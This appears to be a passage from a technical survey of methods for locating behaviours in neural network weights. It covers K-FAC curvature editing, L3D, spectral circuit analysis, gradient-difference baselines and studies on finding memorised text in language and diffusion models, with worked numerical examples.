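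Weights that matter for one behaviour may also affect others. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of the weight changes behind one behaviour that instruction tuning had added to Llama 3.1 8B. One ranking averaged gradients at random points between the base and tuned weights. The other learned its scores by repeatedly restoring different numbers of top-ranked weights to their base values and adjusting the scores based on the result. Restoring the top 1% largely removed the behaviour with either ranking, but accuracy on a general test of instruction following fell from 74.7% to 47.5% with the averaged gradients and only to 71.7% with the learned scores.

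## Using loss curvature to find directions in weight space

Scores for individual weights can miss a behaviour that depends on a combination of weights. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 3 and 1. On ordinary text both inputs are 1, so the neuron outputs 4. On a few memorised passages the inputs are 1 and −1, so it outputs 2. Deleting the second weight changes both outputs to 3. Subtracting (1, −1) from the original weights instead gives (2, 2), which keeps the output at 4 on ordinary text and reduces it to 0 on the memorised passages.

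The response to memorised passages therefore lies along a direction in weight space (a pattern of changes to several weights at once), not in either weight alone.

Curvature can reveal such directions. If 90% of the inputs are (1, 1), 10% are (1, −1), and the loss is half the squared error of the output, the Hessian is

$$0.9\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

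Both diagonal entries are 1, so methods that keep only the diagonal assign the same curvature to both weights. The curvature does differ along the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Here the eigenvectors are (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 1.8, and (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.2. At a minimum of the loss, a step of length $\epsilon$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\epsilon^2$, so the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction.

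### K-FAC for one weight matrix

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix is a million by a million (*A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, 2016), which is far too large to store. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces this matrix with two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices.

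Let the layer compute $s = Wa$ from its input $a$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $s$, for a token drawn from the model's own predictions. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $h$ raises $s_i$ by $h a_j$, so the gradient for that weight is $g_i a_j$. The Fisher information for two weights is the average product of their gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j\, g_k a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l] = G_{ik}A_{jl}.$$

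K-FAC approximates $F_W$ by the Kronecker product $G \otimes A$, which contains every product of an entry of $G$ and an entry of $A$. Here $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ is the covariance of the inputs and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ is the covariance of the output gradients, both computed without subtracting the mean. The approximation assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent. K-FAC also ignores correlations between the gradients of different layers, so it approximates each layer separately.

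Let $u_i$ be an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$. Each pair gives a direction $u_i v_j^\top$, a matrix the same size as $W$. Its curvature is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i^\top g)^2 (v_j^\top a)^2\big] \approx \lambda_i \mu_j.$$

A pair therefore has high curvature if the layer's inputs are often large along $v_j$ and its outputs along $u_i$ often affect the prediction.

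The approximation is exact for a single linear layer with squared loss, according to *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023), but it can fail when inputs and gradients are related. Suppose $(v_j^\top a)^2$ is 2 and $(u_i^\top g)^2$ is 0 on half the tokens, and the values are swapped on the other half. Both average 1, so K-FAC gives a curvature of 1, but the true value, the average of their product, is 0. *Influence functions*, a post about tracing a model's outputs to its training data, describes a correction that keeps the eigenvectors but measures this average directly for each pair of them.

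### Removing the low-curvature directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to separate memorised text from more general abilities. Their main language model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They edited two of the three weight matrices in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25 as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model, and average the products of inputs and of output gradients to get $A$ and $G$.
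2. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both matrices.
3. Rewrite the weight matrix as a sum over pairs, $W = \sum_{ij} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$.
4. Rank the pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, and keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total.
5. Set $C_{ij}$ to zero for all other pairs and add up what remains to get the new weight matrix.

For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for $G$ and 1.8 and 0.2 for $A$, the four pairs have curvatures of 5.4, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which total 8. A 60% threshold keeps only the first pair, and a 90% threshold keeps the first two.

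The ranking ignores $C_{ij}$, the coefficient of each direction in the weights. Under the second-order pruning formula, removing a direction would raise the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$, so the edit can discard a direction with low curvature but a large coefficient. This is acceptable for finding rarely used directions, but it isn't the least damaging way to remove a given number of them.

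### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorisation with high curvature. If a model has memorised one passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights can sharply increase its loss on that passage. But when Merullo and colleagues averaged over many examples, they found that the directions involved in recitation were flatter than those involved in general abilities.

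Both findings can be true. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, and a shared direction has a curvature of 1 on every one of them, so its average is also 1. One memorised example has a curvature of 100 along its own direction, where every other example has zero curvature. The average curvature along the memorised direction is then 100/10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times lower than along the shared direction, even though the curvature on the memorised example itself is a hundred times higher.

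Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, explain the weakening of sharp directions in the average as dilution. If only one example uses a direction, averaging divides the Fisher information along it by the number of examples. This is a better explanation than that of Merullo and colleagues, who describe the sharp directions as largely cancelling. Contributions to the Fisher information can't cancel, because each one is a square and can't be negative.

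They tested this on a small image classifier, using the exact Fisher matrix for each layer instead of K-FAC. They made the classifier memorise 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, then kept only the highest-curvature directions in one layer. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on real images, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together, so the method could not separate memorisation from performance on real images.

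The results were less clear when they mislabelled 10% of the real images instead. Filtering all the layers at once separated the mislabelled images only if the Fisher matrix was computed on correctly labelled images. In the first layer, correctly labelled and mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion to high- and low-curvature directions, which dilution alone would not predict.

### Recitation, facts and arithmetic

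Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorised text activates different directions from other text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activations along the top 10% of directions were 26% stronger on ordinary text than on memorised text, while those along the bottom half were 23% stronger on memorised text. These differences are moderate and spread across broad bands of directions, so they don't identify a direction for any particular passage.

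They then tested the edit on passages from the training data that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens, and on famous historical quotations. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of text to forget and text to keep to learn which individual MLP weights to delete. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into components ordered by size, so that the smallest can be removed without using any data. The table shows how often each model still recited the text exactly, and its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better.

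| Model | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are the more informative test because nobody used them to tune the edits. BalancedSubnet mostly removed the kind of text it had trained on, while K-FAC also suppressed recitation it had not targeted. But SVD did almost as well as K-FAC without using gradients, so the evidence for using curvature is weak in this model. The evidence is stronger in the 1-billion-parameter version, where K-FAC reduced exact recitation of the quotations to 27.7% and SVD reduced it to 39.6%, although BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three.

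None of the edits fully erased the passages. After the K-FAC edit, the average length of text that matched the original rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens when Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompts.

Curvature had a clearer advantage in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs with 10% of the labels randomised. Curvature-based edits to the first and last MLPs reduced the share of wrong labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD suppressed the wrong labels equally well, but recovered only 58.9% of the true ones and raised accuracy on new images to 67.8%.

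In OLMo-2 7B, the edit also damaged some abilities far more than others.

| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA with the source article | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

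BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but did much less harm to arithmetic and factual knowledge, so general damage doesn't explain this pattern. In one mathematics problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts also fell more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

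The improvement on Boolean expressions may not reflect better reasoning. In the example Merullo and colleagues print, the edited model made two mistakes that happened to give the right answer. It grouped the terms wrongly and evaluated "False or not True" as true.

### What an unlabelled direction can locate

Merullo and colleagues computed the directions without labelling any text as memorised, factual or arithmetical, so curvature ranks directions by how widely the model uses them across the data, not by behaviour. The low-curvature part of the model contains recited passages, rare facts and arithmetic, and removing all of it at once can't show which directions serve which purpose.

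Linking directions to a task requires examples of the task. Activations on simple sums, for instance, were relatively strong along the bottom half of the directions, as were activations on memorised text. Merullo and colleagues also needed memorised examples to choose which layers to edit, because they searched for the layers where the edit worked best.

It also remains unclear why arithmetic depends on these directions. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few training examples use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

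For model editing, *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to low-curvature directions, so that they disturb existing abilities as little as possible. The drops in OLMo-2's performance suggest that researchers should check such edits on arithmetic and rare facts, because averaging over ordinary text can make both look unimportant.

### Directions that few inputs use

Eigenvectors have another limitation, which is that they are always at right angles to one another. Suppose one mechanism produces gradients along (1, 0) and another, equally common, produces gradients along (0.6, 0.8). The average outer product is

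$$\begin{pmatrix}0.68&0.24\\0.24&0.32\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2). Both are blends of the two mechanisms. Yet the individual gradients reveal the mechanisms easily, because each gradient lies along just one of them.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses this sparsity to find the directions. Its method, L3D, pairs each input with another chosen at random and computes the gradient of the divergence between the two outputs with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of directions that can reconstruct these gradients using only the largest 10% of the coefficients in each batch. The directions need not be at right angles to each other.

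L3D was tested on small networks with known mechanisms. One had ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, so the calculations for different inputs had to share weights. L3D found one direction for each input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%, and the coefficients recovered from those directions closely matched the true ones ($R^2$ = 0.92). In a deeper network that squared each of its five inputs, the directions were again correct but the error was 32%, partly because L3D could use only 10% of the directions, an average of half a direction per sample.

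Moving the weights of these toy networks along one direction mainly changed the outputs for the relevant input. Chrisman and colleagues did not repeat this test on real models, so the evidence from those models is only suggestive. They decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model, trained on children's stories, into 100 directions. Some had an obvious interpretation, such as predicting "you" after "Thank", but the reconstruction error was 40%. In an image classifier the error was 23%, yet the directions were harder to interpret, so a lower error doesn't guarantee more meaningful directions.

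Like K-FAC, L3D does not start from a particular behaviour. Chrisman and colleagues suggest replacing its random pairs with pairs that differ in a chosen behaviour, which would make it a localisation method.

### Gradients of paraphrased prompts

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA) to rank components for a chosen task without corrupted prompts. They used 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases. The gradient of the task metric with respect to the weights should contain a part that the paraphrases share and a part that depends on the wording, so averaging over the paraphrases should reduce the part that depends on wording.

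SCA treats the attention weights and MLP weights of each layer as separate blocks. For each block, it puts the averaged gradients $\bar g_1, \dots, \bar g_N$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Gamma$ and computes the singular value decomposition $\Gamma = U\Sigma V^\top$. The link to curvature follows from multiplying $\Gamma$ by its transpose:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar g_i \bar g_i^\top = \frac{1}{N}\Gamma\Gamma^\top = U\,\frac{\Sigma^2}{N}\,U^\top.$$

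If each column were the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer on one prompt, the left side would be the empirical Fisher matrix and the columns of $U$ would be its eigenvectors. With only 100 gradients, SCA can compute the columns of $U$ from a $100 \times 100$ matrix, so it doesn't need K-FAC's independence assumption.

Unlike the empirical Fisher, SCA averages gradients over paraphrases before squaring them, and it uses a metric such as the logit difference instead of the log-probability. When a model chooses between two answers, the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability is the gradient of the logit difference times the probability of the wrong answer. The empirical Fisher therefore gives little weight to prompts that the model answers correctly and confidently, while SCA doesn't reduce their weight.

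SCA keeps enough columns of $U$ to account for 95% of the squared singular values. The score for a component $c$ with $d_c$ weights is

$$I(c) = r \cdot \frac{\lVert U_c \rVert^2}{d_c},$$

where $U_c$ contains the rows of $U$ for that component's weights. The factor $r$ measures how well the block's gradients agree in direction, from 0 to 1. The score counts every retained direction equally, however small its singular value. It also leaves out the values of the weights, so it measures sensitivity to changes and doesn't estimate the effect of deleting a component.

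Zhang and colleagues compared SCA with three versions of edge attribution patching on twelve tasks. They patched the top-ranked heads together and measured how quickly the metric approached its value with all heads patched. In GPT-2 small, SCA did about as well as the other methods on nine tasks, and on four of those it did better within the top ten heads. On the remaining three tasks, SCA needed 20 to 40 heads to close 80% of the gap, while the versions of edge attribution patching that use integrated gradients needed 5 to 15.

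The results were weaker in Pythia-160M. SCA was comparable on six tasks, slower on three that involve gender or professions, and erratic on one. Every method gave unstable results on the two Greater-Than tasks, because patching all the heads changed the metric too little to give a reliable scale.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, SCA's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did the top ten from integrated gradients. Further down the ranking, SCA missed many of the heads that detect repeated names. Its average precision over the whole ranking was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for edge attribution patching and about 0.18 for chance. Average precision did not improve with more paraphrases; it was 0.68 with two and 0.65 with fifteen.

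Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shared directions matter, because ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did much worse on all twelve tasks. But SCA also puts layers on the same scale, since the squared entries of $U$ for a block add up to the number of directions kept, however large the block's gradients are. The simple ranking doesn't, so layers with large gradients can dominate it. Dividing each head's gradient size by the total for its block would show how much of the improvement comes from the decomposition and how much from the rescaling.

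## Gradient differences and other cheap baselines

Curvature scores and gradient decompositions are worth their extra compute only if they find parts of the network that simpler scores miss. The gradient difference is a natural simple baseline, which ranks parts by how much their gradients on examples of the behaviour differ from their gradients on control examples. Even simpler rankings, including random ones, help to show how much the gradient difference contributes.

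### Seven simple rankings

Let $B$ be a set of examples of the behaviour and $C$ a set of control examples. For one part of the model, $\bar a_B$ and $\bar g_B$ are the average activation and average gradient on $B$, and $q_B$ is the average squared length of the gradients on single examples. $\bar a_C$, $\bar g_C$ and $q_C$ are the same quantities for $C$. The part's weights are $w$ before fine-tuning and $w'$ after.

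| Baseline | Score | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | a random number | none |
| Weight size | $\lVert w \rVert$ | none |
| Activation difference | $\lVert \bar a_B - \bar a_C \rVert$ | a forward pass for each example |
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \bar g_B \rVert$ | a forward and a backward pass for each behaviour example |
| Gradient difference | $\lVert \bar g_B - \bar g_C \rVert$ | a forward and a backward pass for each example in both sets |
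| Squared-gradient ratio | $q_B / (q_C + \epsilon)$ | the same, but with a separate gradient for each example |
| Weight movement | $\lVert w' - w \rVert$ | none, if both sets of weights are available |

Each pass scores every part of the model at once. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. Selective synaptic dampening, a method for making a model forget chosen training examples, compares squared gradients in a similar way.

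Most of these scores are biased towards large parts. If every weight has a gradient of 1, a part with 100 weights has a gradient norm of 10 and a part with 10,000 weights has a norm of 100. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of weights removes this bias.

Here, "gradient difference" means one gradient subtracted from another. Some papers instead use the term for an activation or weight difference multiplied by a gradient, which is the score used in attribution patching or its equivalent for weights.

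### Half of a first-order score

A first-order estimate multiplies the size of a change by the slope of the metric, and most of the baselines use only one factor. Some measure only the size of the change: activation difference for patching, weight size for deletion, and weight movement for transplanting fine-tuned weights. These baselines don't measure whether the metric responds to the change. The gradient norm and the gradient difference measure the response but leave out the size of the change.

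Omitting a factor saves almost no computation once the gradient is available, because it avoids only one multiplication per number. It can also make the ranking worse, as Datta and colleagues found when they deleted weights from language models. The full product is therefore a better default for estimating the effect of a patch or a deletion, and the one-factor scores are mainly useful as controls.

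The gradient norm is easier to justify when there is no particular replacement value, for example when researchers want to know which weights to train. It then measures how much a small change to those weights could alter the loss.

Activation differences need no gradients at all, which makes them attractive for a first search. *Finding NeMo* (2024) used them to look for neurons that make diffusion models reproduce training images. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For each neuron, the method computes

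$$z = \frac{a(y) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $a(y)$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on a memorised prompt $y$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on prompts that the model has not memorised. It then switches off the neurons with the most extreme values.

Suppose two neurons both average 1 on ordinary prompts, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. If the first rises to 2 and the second to 5, their $z$ values are 10 and 2, even though the second changed four times as much. *Finding NeMo* therefore also includes the neurons with the highest absolute activations in each layer. The result is only an initial set of candidates, because an unusual activation might not affect the image.

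### When the control set changes nothing

In one common case, subtracting the control gradient has no effect on the ranking. Suppose that examples of the behaviour make up a share $p$ of the training data, that the control set is all the rest, and that training has brought the average gradient of the loss to zero:

$$p\,\bar g_B + (1-p)\,\bar g_C = 0.$$

Then $\bar g_C = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar g_B$, and the gradient difference is

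$$\bar g_B - \bar g_C = \frac{\bar g_B}{1-p}.$$

Every part's gradient difference is the same multiple of its behaviour gradient, so the two scores rank the parts identically. If the behaviour accounts for a fraction $p$ = 1% of the data, subtracting the control gradient increases every score by only about 1%. Dividing the norm of the average behaviour gradient by the norm of the average control gradient gives $(1-p)/p$ for every part, so this ratio cannot rank the parts at all.

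The average gradient of a real model is rarely exactly zero. If it is $\bar g$, the difference becomes

$$\bar g_B - \bar g_C = \frac{\bar g_B - \bar g}{1-p}.$$

Subtracting the control-set gradient then removes the average gradient that remains after training. This can change the ranking if the leftover gradient is large. For example, if the behaviour is rare, two weights with behaviour gradients of 5 and 3 and leftover gradients of 4 and 0 have differences of about 1 and 3, which reverses their order.

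Some of the leftover gradient can come from weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. If the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, training settles where $\bar g = -\lambda w$. The difference is then proportional to $\bar g_B + \lambda w$, so the subtraction makes the score depend partly on weight size.

A control set can contribute more when researchers choose matched examples instead of using the rest of the training data, or when the metric is one that training did not minimise, such as a logit difference. The limit also doesn't apply to squared gradients, because they can't cancel.

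### What subtraction can hide

The following example shows how the scores differ for four weights. Each set contains two examples, and $\epsilon$ is zero.

| Weight | Behaviour gradients | Control gradients | Gradient norm | Gradient difference | Squared-gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 16 |
| C | 3, −3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
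| D | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 400 |

The behaviour is most sensitive to A, but the gradient difference gives it zero because the control task uses it equally. That score is correct for finding weights specific to the behaviour but wrong for finding every weight the behaviour needs.

C strongly affects the two behaviour examples in opposite directions, so its average behaviour gradient is zero. Its gradient difference of 1 comes entirely from the control set. Squaring before averaging avoids this cancellation, but the ratio then ranks D first, although D has almost no influence on anything. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 lowers D's ratio to 0.04 but B's only to 15.4.

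Gradient differences also share the weaknesses of other local, one-at-a-time scores. They can't detect saturated parts, or pairs of parts that matter only in combination. They also give small weights higher scores, since the smaller of two weights in series has the larger gradient.

Subtracting gradients can rank activations in the reverse of the correct order. On a matched pair of prompts, the subtraction estimates curvature and removes the shared slope that attribution patching uses. For the earlier function $M(a,b) = 3a - a^2 + 2ab$, it gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 2, while their isolated effects are 2 and 0.

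The choice of control text matters too, because gradients depend heavily on the exact answer. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used gradients from a 1.2-billion-parameter model to match rewritten training examples to their originals, choosing among five similar candidates. When another model had paraphrased both the question and the answer, the full gradient identified the original 99.3% of the time. When the tested model had written its own answer to the paraphrased question, accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Controls whose answers differ from the behaviour examples in many irrelevant ways may therefore produce large gradient differences unrelated to the behaviour.

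### Weights behind memorised paragraphs

Memorised text is a convenient test case because researchers can compare a model's output with its training data. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 training passages, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them. Their non-memorised set contained 12,422 passages for which the model matched at most ten tokens before the first mismatch.

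They divided the model's weights into 600 parts, including separate query, key, value and output matrices for each attention head. Each part's score was the largest absolute gradient among its weights. Non-memorised passages gave larger gradients overall because the model predicts them less well, but memorised passages had a larger share of their gradient in the lower layers.

Direct subtraction could hide such a pattern. If the low and high layers have gradients of 2 and 1 on memorised text and 3 and 6 on other text, the absolute differences are 1 and 5, which points to the high layer. But the low layer has two thirds of the total on memorised text and one third on other text. Comparing each layer's share removes the difference in the gradients' overall size between the two kinds of text.

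The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 had the highest score. Its size doesn't explain this, because each MLP matrix has 48 times as many weights and so more chances to contain an extreme gradient. The head also attends mainly to rare words, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency. However, activation patching pointed to other components.

To test whether the high-gradient weights were useful for editing, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to stop reciting memorised passages while keeping its continuations of the control passages. They trained either all the weights, the 0.1% with the largest gradients, or a random 0.1%. Training the high-gradient weights removed the most memorised text and disturbed the control passages least, while training the random weights failed.

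This does not test a contrastive score, because the control passages had no influence on which weights were in the top 0.1%. The training objective penalised the KL divergence between the model's current and original predictions on those passages. The gradient of that divergence is zero until the weights change, which is also why it can't be used for edge attribution patching. The initial ranking therefore used only the gradients on memorised text, and the control passages affected only the later updates.

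Random weights are also an easy baseline to beat here. The experiment uses Adam, which moves each trained weight by about the same distance on its first step, however small the gradient. To first order, the loss therefore changes in proportion to the sum of the chosen weights' absolute gradients, and the top 0.1% has the largest sum of any set of that size. A harder control would draw random weights from the same layers and matrices, or use the weights with the largest gradients on unrelated passages.

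Later experiments complicate the link with lower layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced verbatim recitation while preserving performance by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers. It examines different forms of memorisation separately to explain the conflict. The two kinds of experiment also measure different things, since switching off a late block can stop a passage from reaching the output regardless of where the model stores it.

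### Finding information in known places

Success at unlearning is indirect evidence about location, as Hase and colleagues showed for editing facts. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built a test in which the location was known. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether localisation methods could find those neurons. Choosing 1% of the neurons in each layer at random would find 1% of the trained neurons on average.

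A second benchmark used passages that models had memorised during ordinary training. Since nobody knows where those passages are stored, Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much the model lost of the target passage and of other memorised passages.

Two benchmarks compared five methods for locating the neurons responsible for memorised text: activation size, integrated gradients, switching off neurons one at a time, and two methods adapted from pruning, Slimming and Hard Concrete. The methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. The pruning methods did well on both, especially Hard Concrete. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete made the model forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage on average. All five methods also damaged other memorised passages, so the selected neurons were not specific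 to one text.

Weight movement would solve the first benchmark perfectly, because the benchmark trains only some weights and freezes the rest. That wouldn't show that movement can locate information learned in ordinary training, when nearly every weight changes. The benchmark also counts unchanged neurons as errors, even if the model needs them to recite the new sentence. Neither benchmark tested a gradient difference, so the success of the pruning methods doesn't show how far a gradient difference would fall behind them.

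### First and second derivatives in image generators

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compares gradient differences directly with Hessian differences. Its goal was to find copied regions of generated images, so its results are only indirect evidence about scoring network components.

A diffusion model estimates the gradient of an image's log-probability with respect to the image itself, known as the score. If the model has memorised a region, changing it slightly makes the image much less probable, so the log-probability is sharply curved there. But a plain black background is also sharply curved, simply because the prompt asks for one. Kim and Lee remove this ordinary curvature by subtracting a reference, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier version of the model:

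$$\Delta h = \operatorname{diag}(-H) - \operatorname{diag}(-H_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \Delta s = (s - s_{\text{ref}})^2.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the log-probability, $s$ is the score, and both formulas give one value for each image location. With the no-prompt reference, the two formulas agree on average over the prompts that could have produced the image. This follows from the identity that connects Fisher information with the Hessian. In practice the score difference uses one prompt, so it is a noisier estimate, but it needs no second derivatives.

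The table shows how well each map matched the copied region in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The measure is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The columns for mixed images also include images with no copied content and, for v1.4, fully copied images.

| Map | v1.4, partly copied | v1.4, mixed | v2.1, partly copied | v2.1, mixed |
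|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image marked | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.325 |
| Curvature without a reference | 0.586 | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.500 |
| Curvature difference, no prompt | 0.899 | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.866 |
| Score difference, no prompt | 0.830 | 0.918 | 0.785 | 0.794 |
| Curvature difference, earlier version | 0.921 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| Score difference, earlier version | 0.863 | 0.654 | 0.920 | 0.844 |

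For partly copied images, curvature alone was hardly better than marking the whole image. Adding a reference raised the result by about 0.3 in both models. Using second derivatives instead of first derivatives then added only 0.03 to 0.16.

The large gap in the mixed v1.4 images arose because the score difference produced isolated bright points in images with no copied content, and one such point reduces that image's match to zero. Smoothing the map over 13 by 13 pixel blocks raised the average from 0.654 to 0.820.

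Score differences were as good as curvature differences for deciding whether an image contains any memorised content, and they take less computation. With the no-prompt reference, both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.997 on v1.4. On v2.1, the area was 0.997 for score differences and 0.995 for curvature differences. Averaging over the whole image removes much of the noise that makes individual locations unreliable. Researchers could expect a similar benefit from averaging noisy gradient scores over many weights, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

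Kim and Lee's comparison doesn't include the score without a reference, so it can't show how much the subtraction helps a first-order method. A second-order method doesn't always need a reference. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, trace the problem with raw curvature to how a denoiser treats smooth regions. If the denoiser estimates each pixel in a smooth region by averaging 100 noisy neighbours, changing one pixel by 1 changes the estimate at that pixel by only 0.01, almost the same as the change of 0 in a memorised region. But if all 100 pixels change by 1, the estimate changes by 1 in the smooth region and still by 0 in the memorised one.

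Their method measures this response to a shared change and needs neither a prompt-free model nor an earlier version. With a first step that detects whether an image contains memorised content, it did best in eight of ten settings. On a generator that doesn't use prompts, it raised the match from 0.872 to 0.928. A control set can therefore compensate for a score that mixes two causes, but a score that separates them may work better.

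### Weight movement as a substitute for Fisher information

Measuring weight movement requires no examples or gradients beyond those already used in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that it can replace Fisher information. Their method trains a model on a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks to avoid erasing earlier skills.

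They show that after $N$ steps of plain gradient descent on random samples, with learning rate $\eta$, the expected squared movement of weight $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\Delta w_k)^2] = \eta^2 \sigma_A^2\, C_k F_{kk}, \qquad C_k = N^2\rho_k^2 + N(q_k - \rho_k^2).$$

$F_{kk}$ is the diagonal Fisher information, and $\sigma_A^2$ is the average squared advantage. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward. $\rho_k$ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the rewards push the weight in one direction. If large gradients are no more likely with large advantages than with small ones, $q_k$ is 1. Movement and Fisher information give the same ranking if $C_k$ is the same for every weight.

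When $C_k$ varies, the ranking can reverse. For example, suppose two weights both have $q_k = 1$ over 100 steps. The first has a Fisher information of 4 and no consistent push, so $C_k = 100$ and the product is 400. The second has a Fisher information of 1 and $\rho_k = 0.5$, so $C_k$ and the product are both 2,575. The second weight typically moves about 2.5 times as far, although its Fisher information is a quarter as large. Ranking consistently pushed weights higher may help find what training changed, but it makes movement a poor estimate of sensitivity.

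The proof also treats the Fisher information as constant during training and assumes plain gradient descent. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which removes much of the dependence on Fisher information.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on five visual reasoning tasks with Qwen3-VL-4B. After all five, average accuracy was 67.32% when they protected the weights that had moved most, 56.15% when they protected the same number of random weights, and 55.93% with no protection. Their penalty was proportional to the absolute change in each protected weight. When they used a squared penalty on the weights that had moved most, accuracy was only 57.36%, so choosing those weights helped much less with that penalty.

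The result supports using movement to choose which weights to protect, but it isn't strong evidence that movement is linked to Fisher information. Reversing a large change to a weight can erase what the model learned in training even if the weight's Fisher information is low.

Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, compared movement with Fisher and Hessian scores. They trained an image classifier on 100 classes, introduced in ten groups. Early in the training for each new group, they kept the 20% of weights with the highest scores and moved the rest halfway back to their previous values. The table shows average accuracy (%) when the classifier could keep 20, 200 or 500 old examples per class for further training.

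| Score for choosing weights | 20 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight movement | 51.93 | 73.02 | 77.90 |
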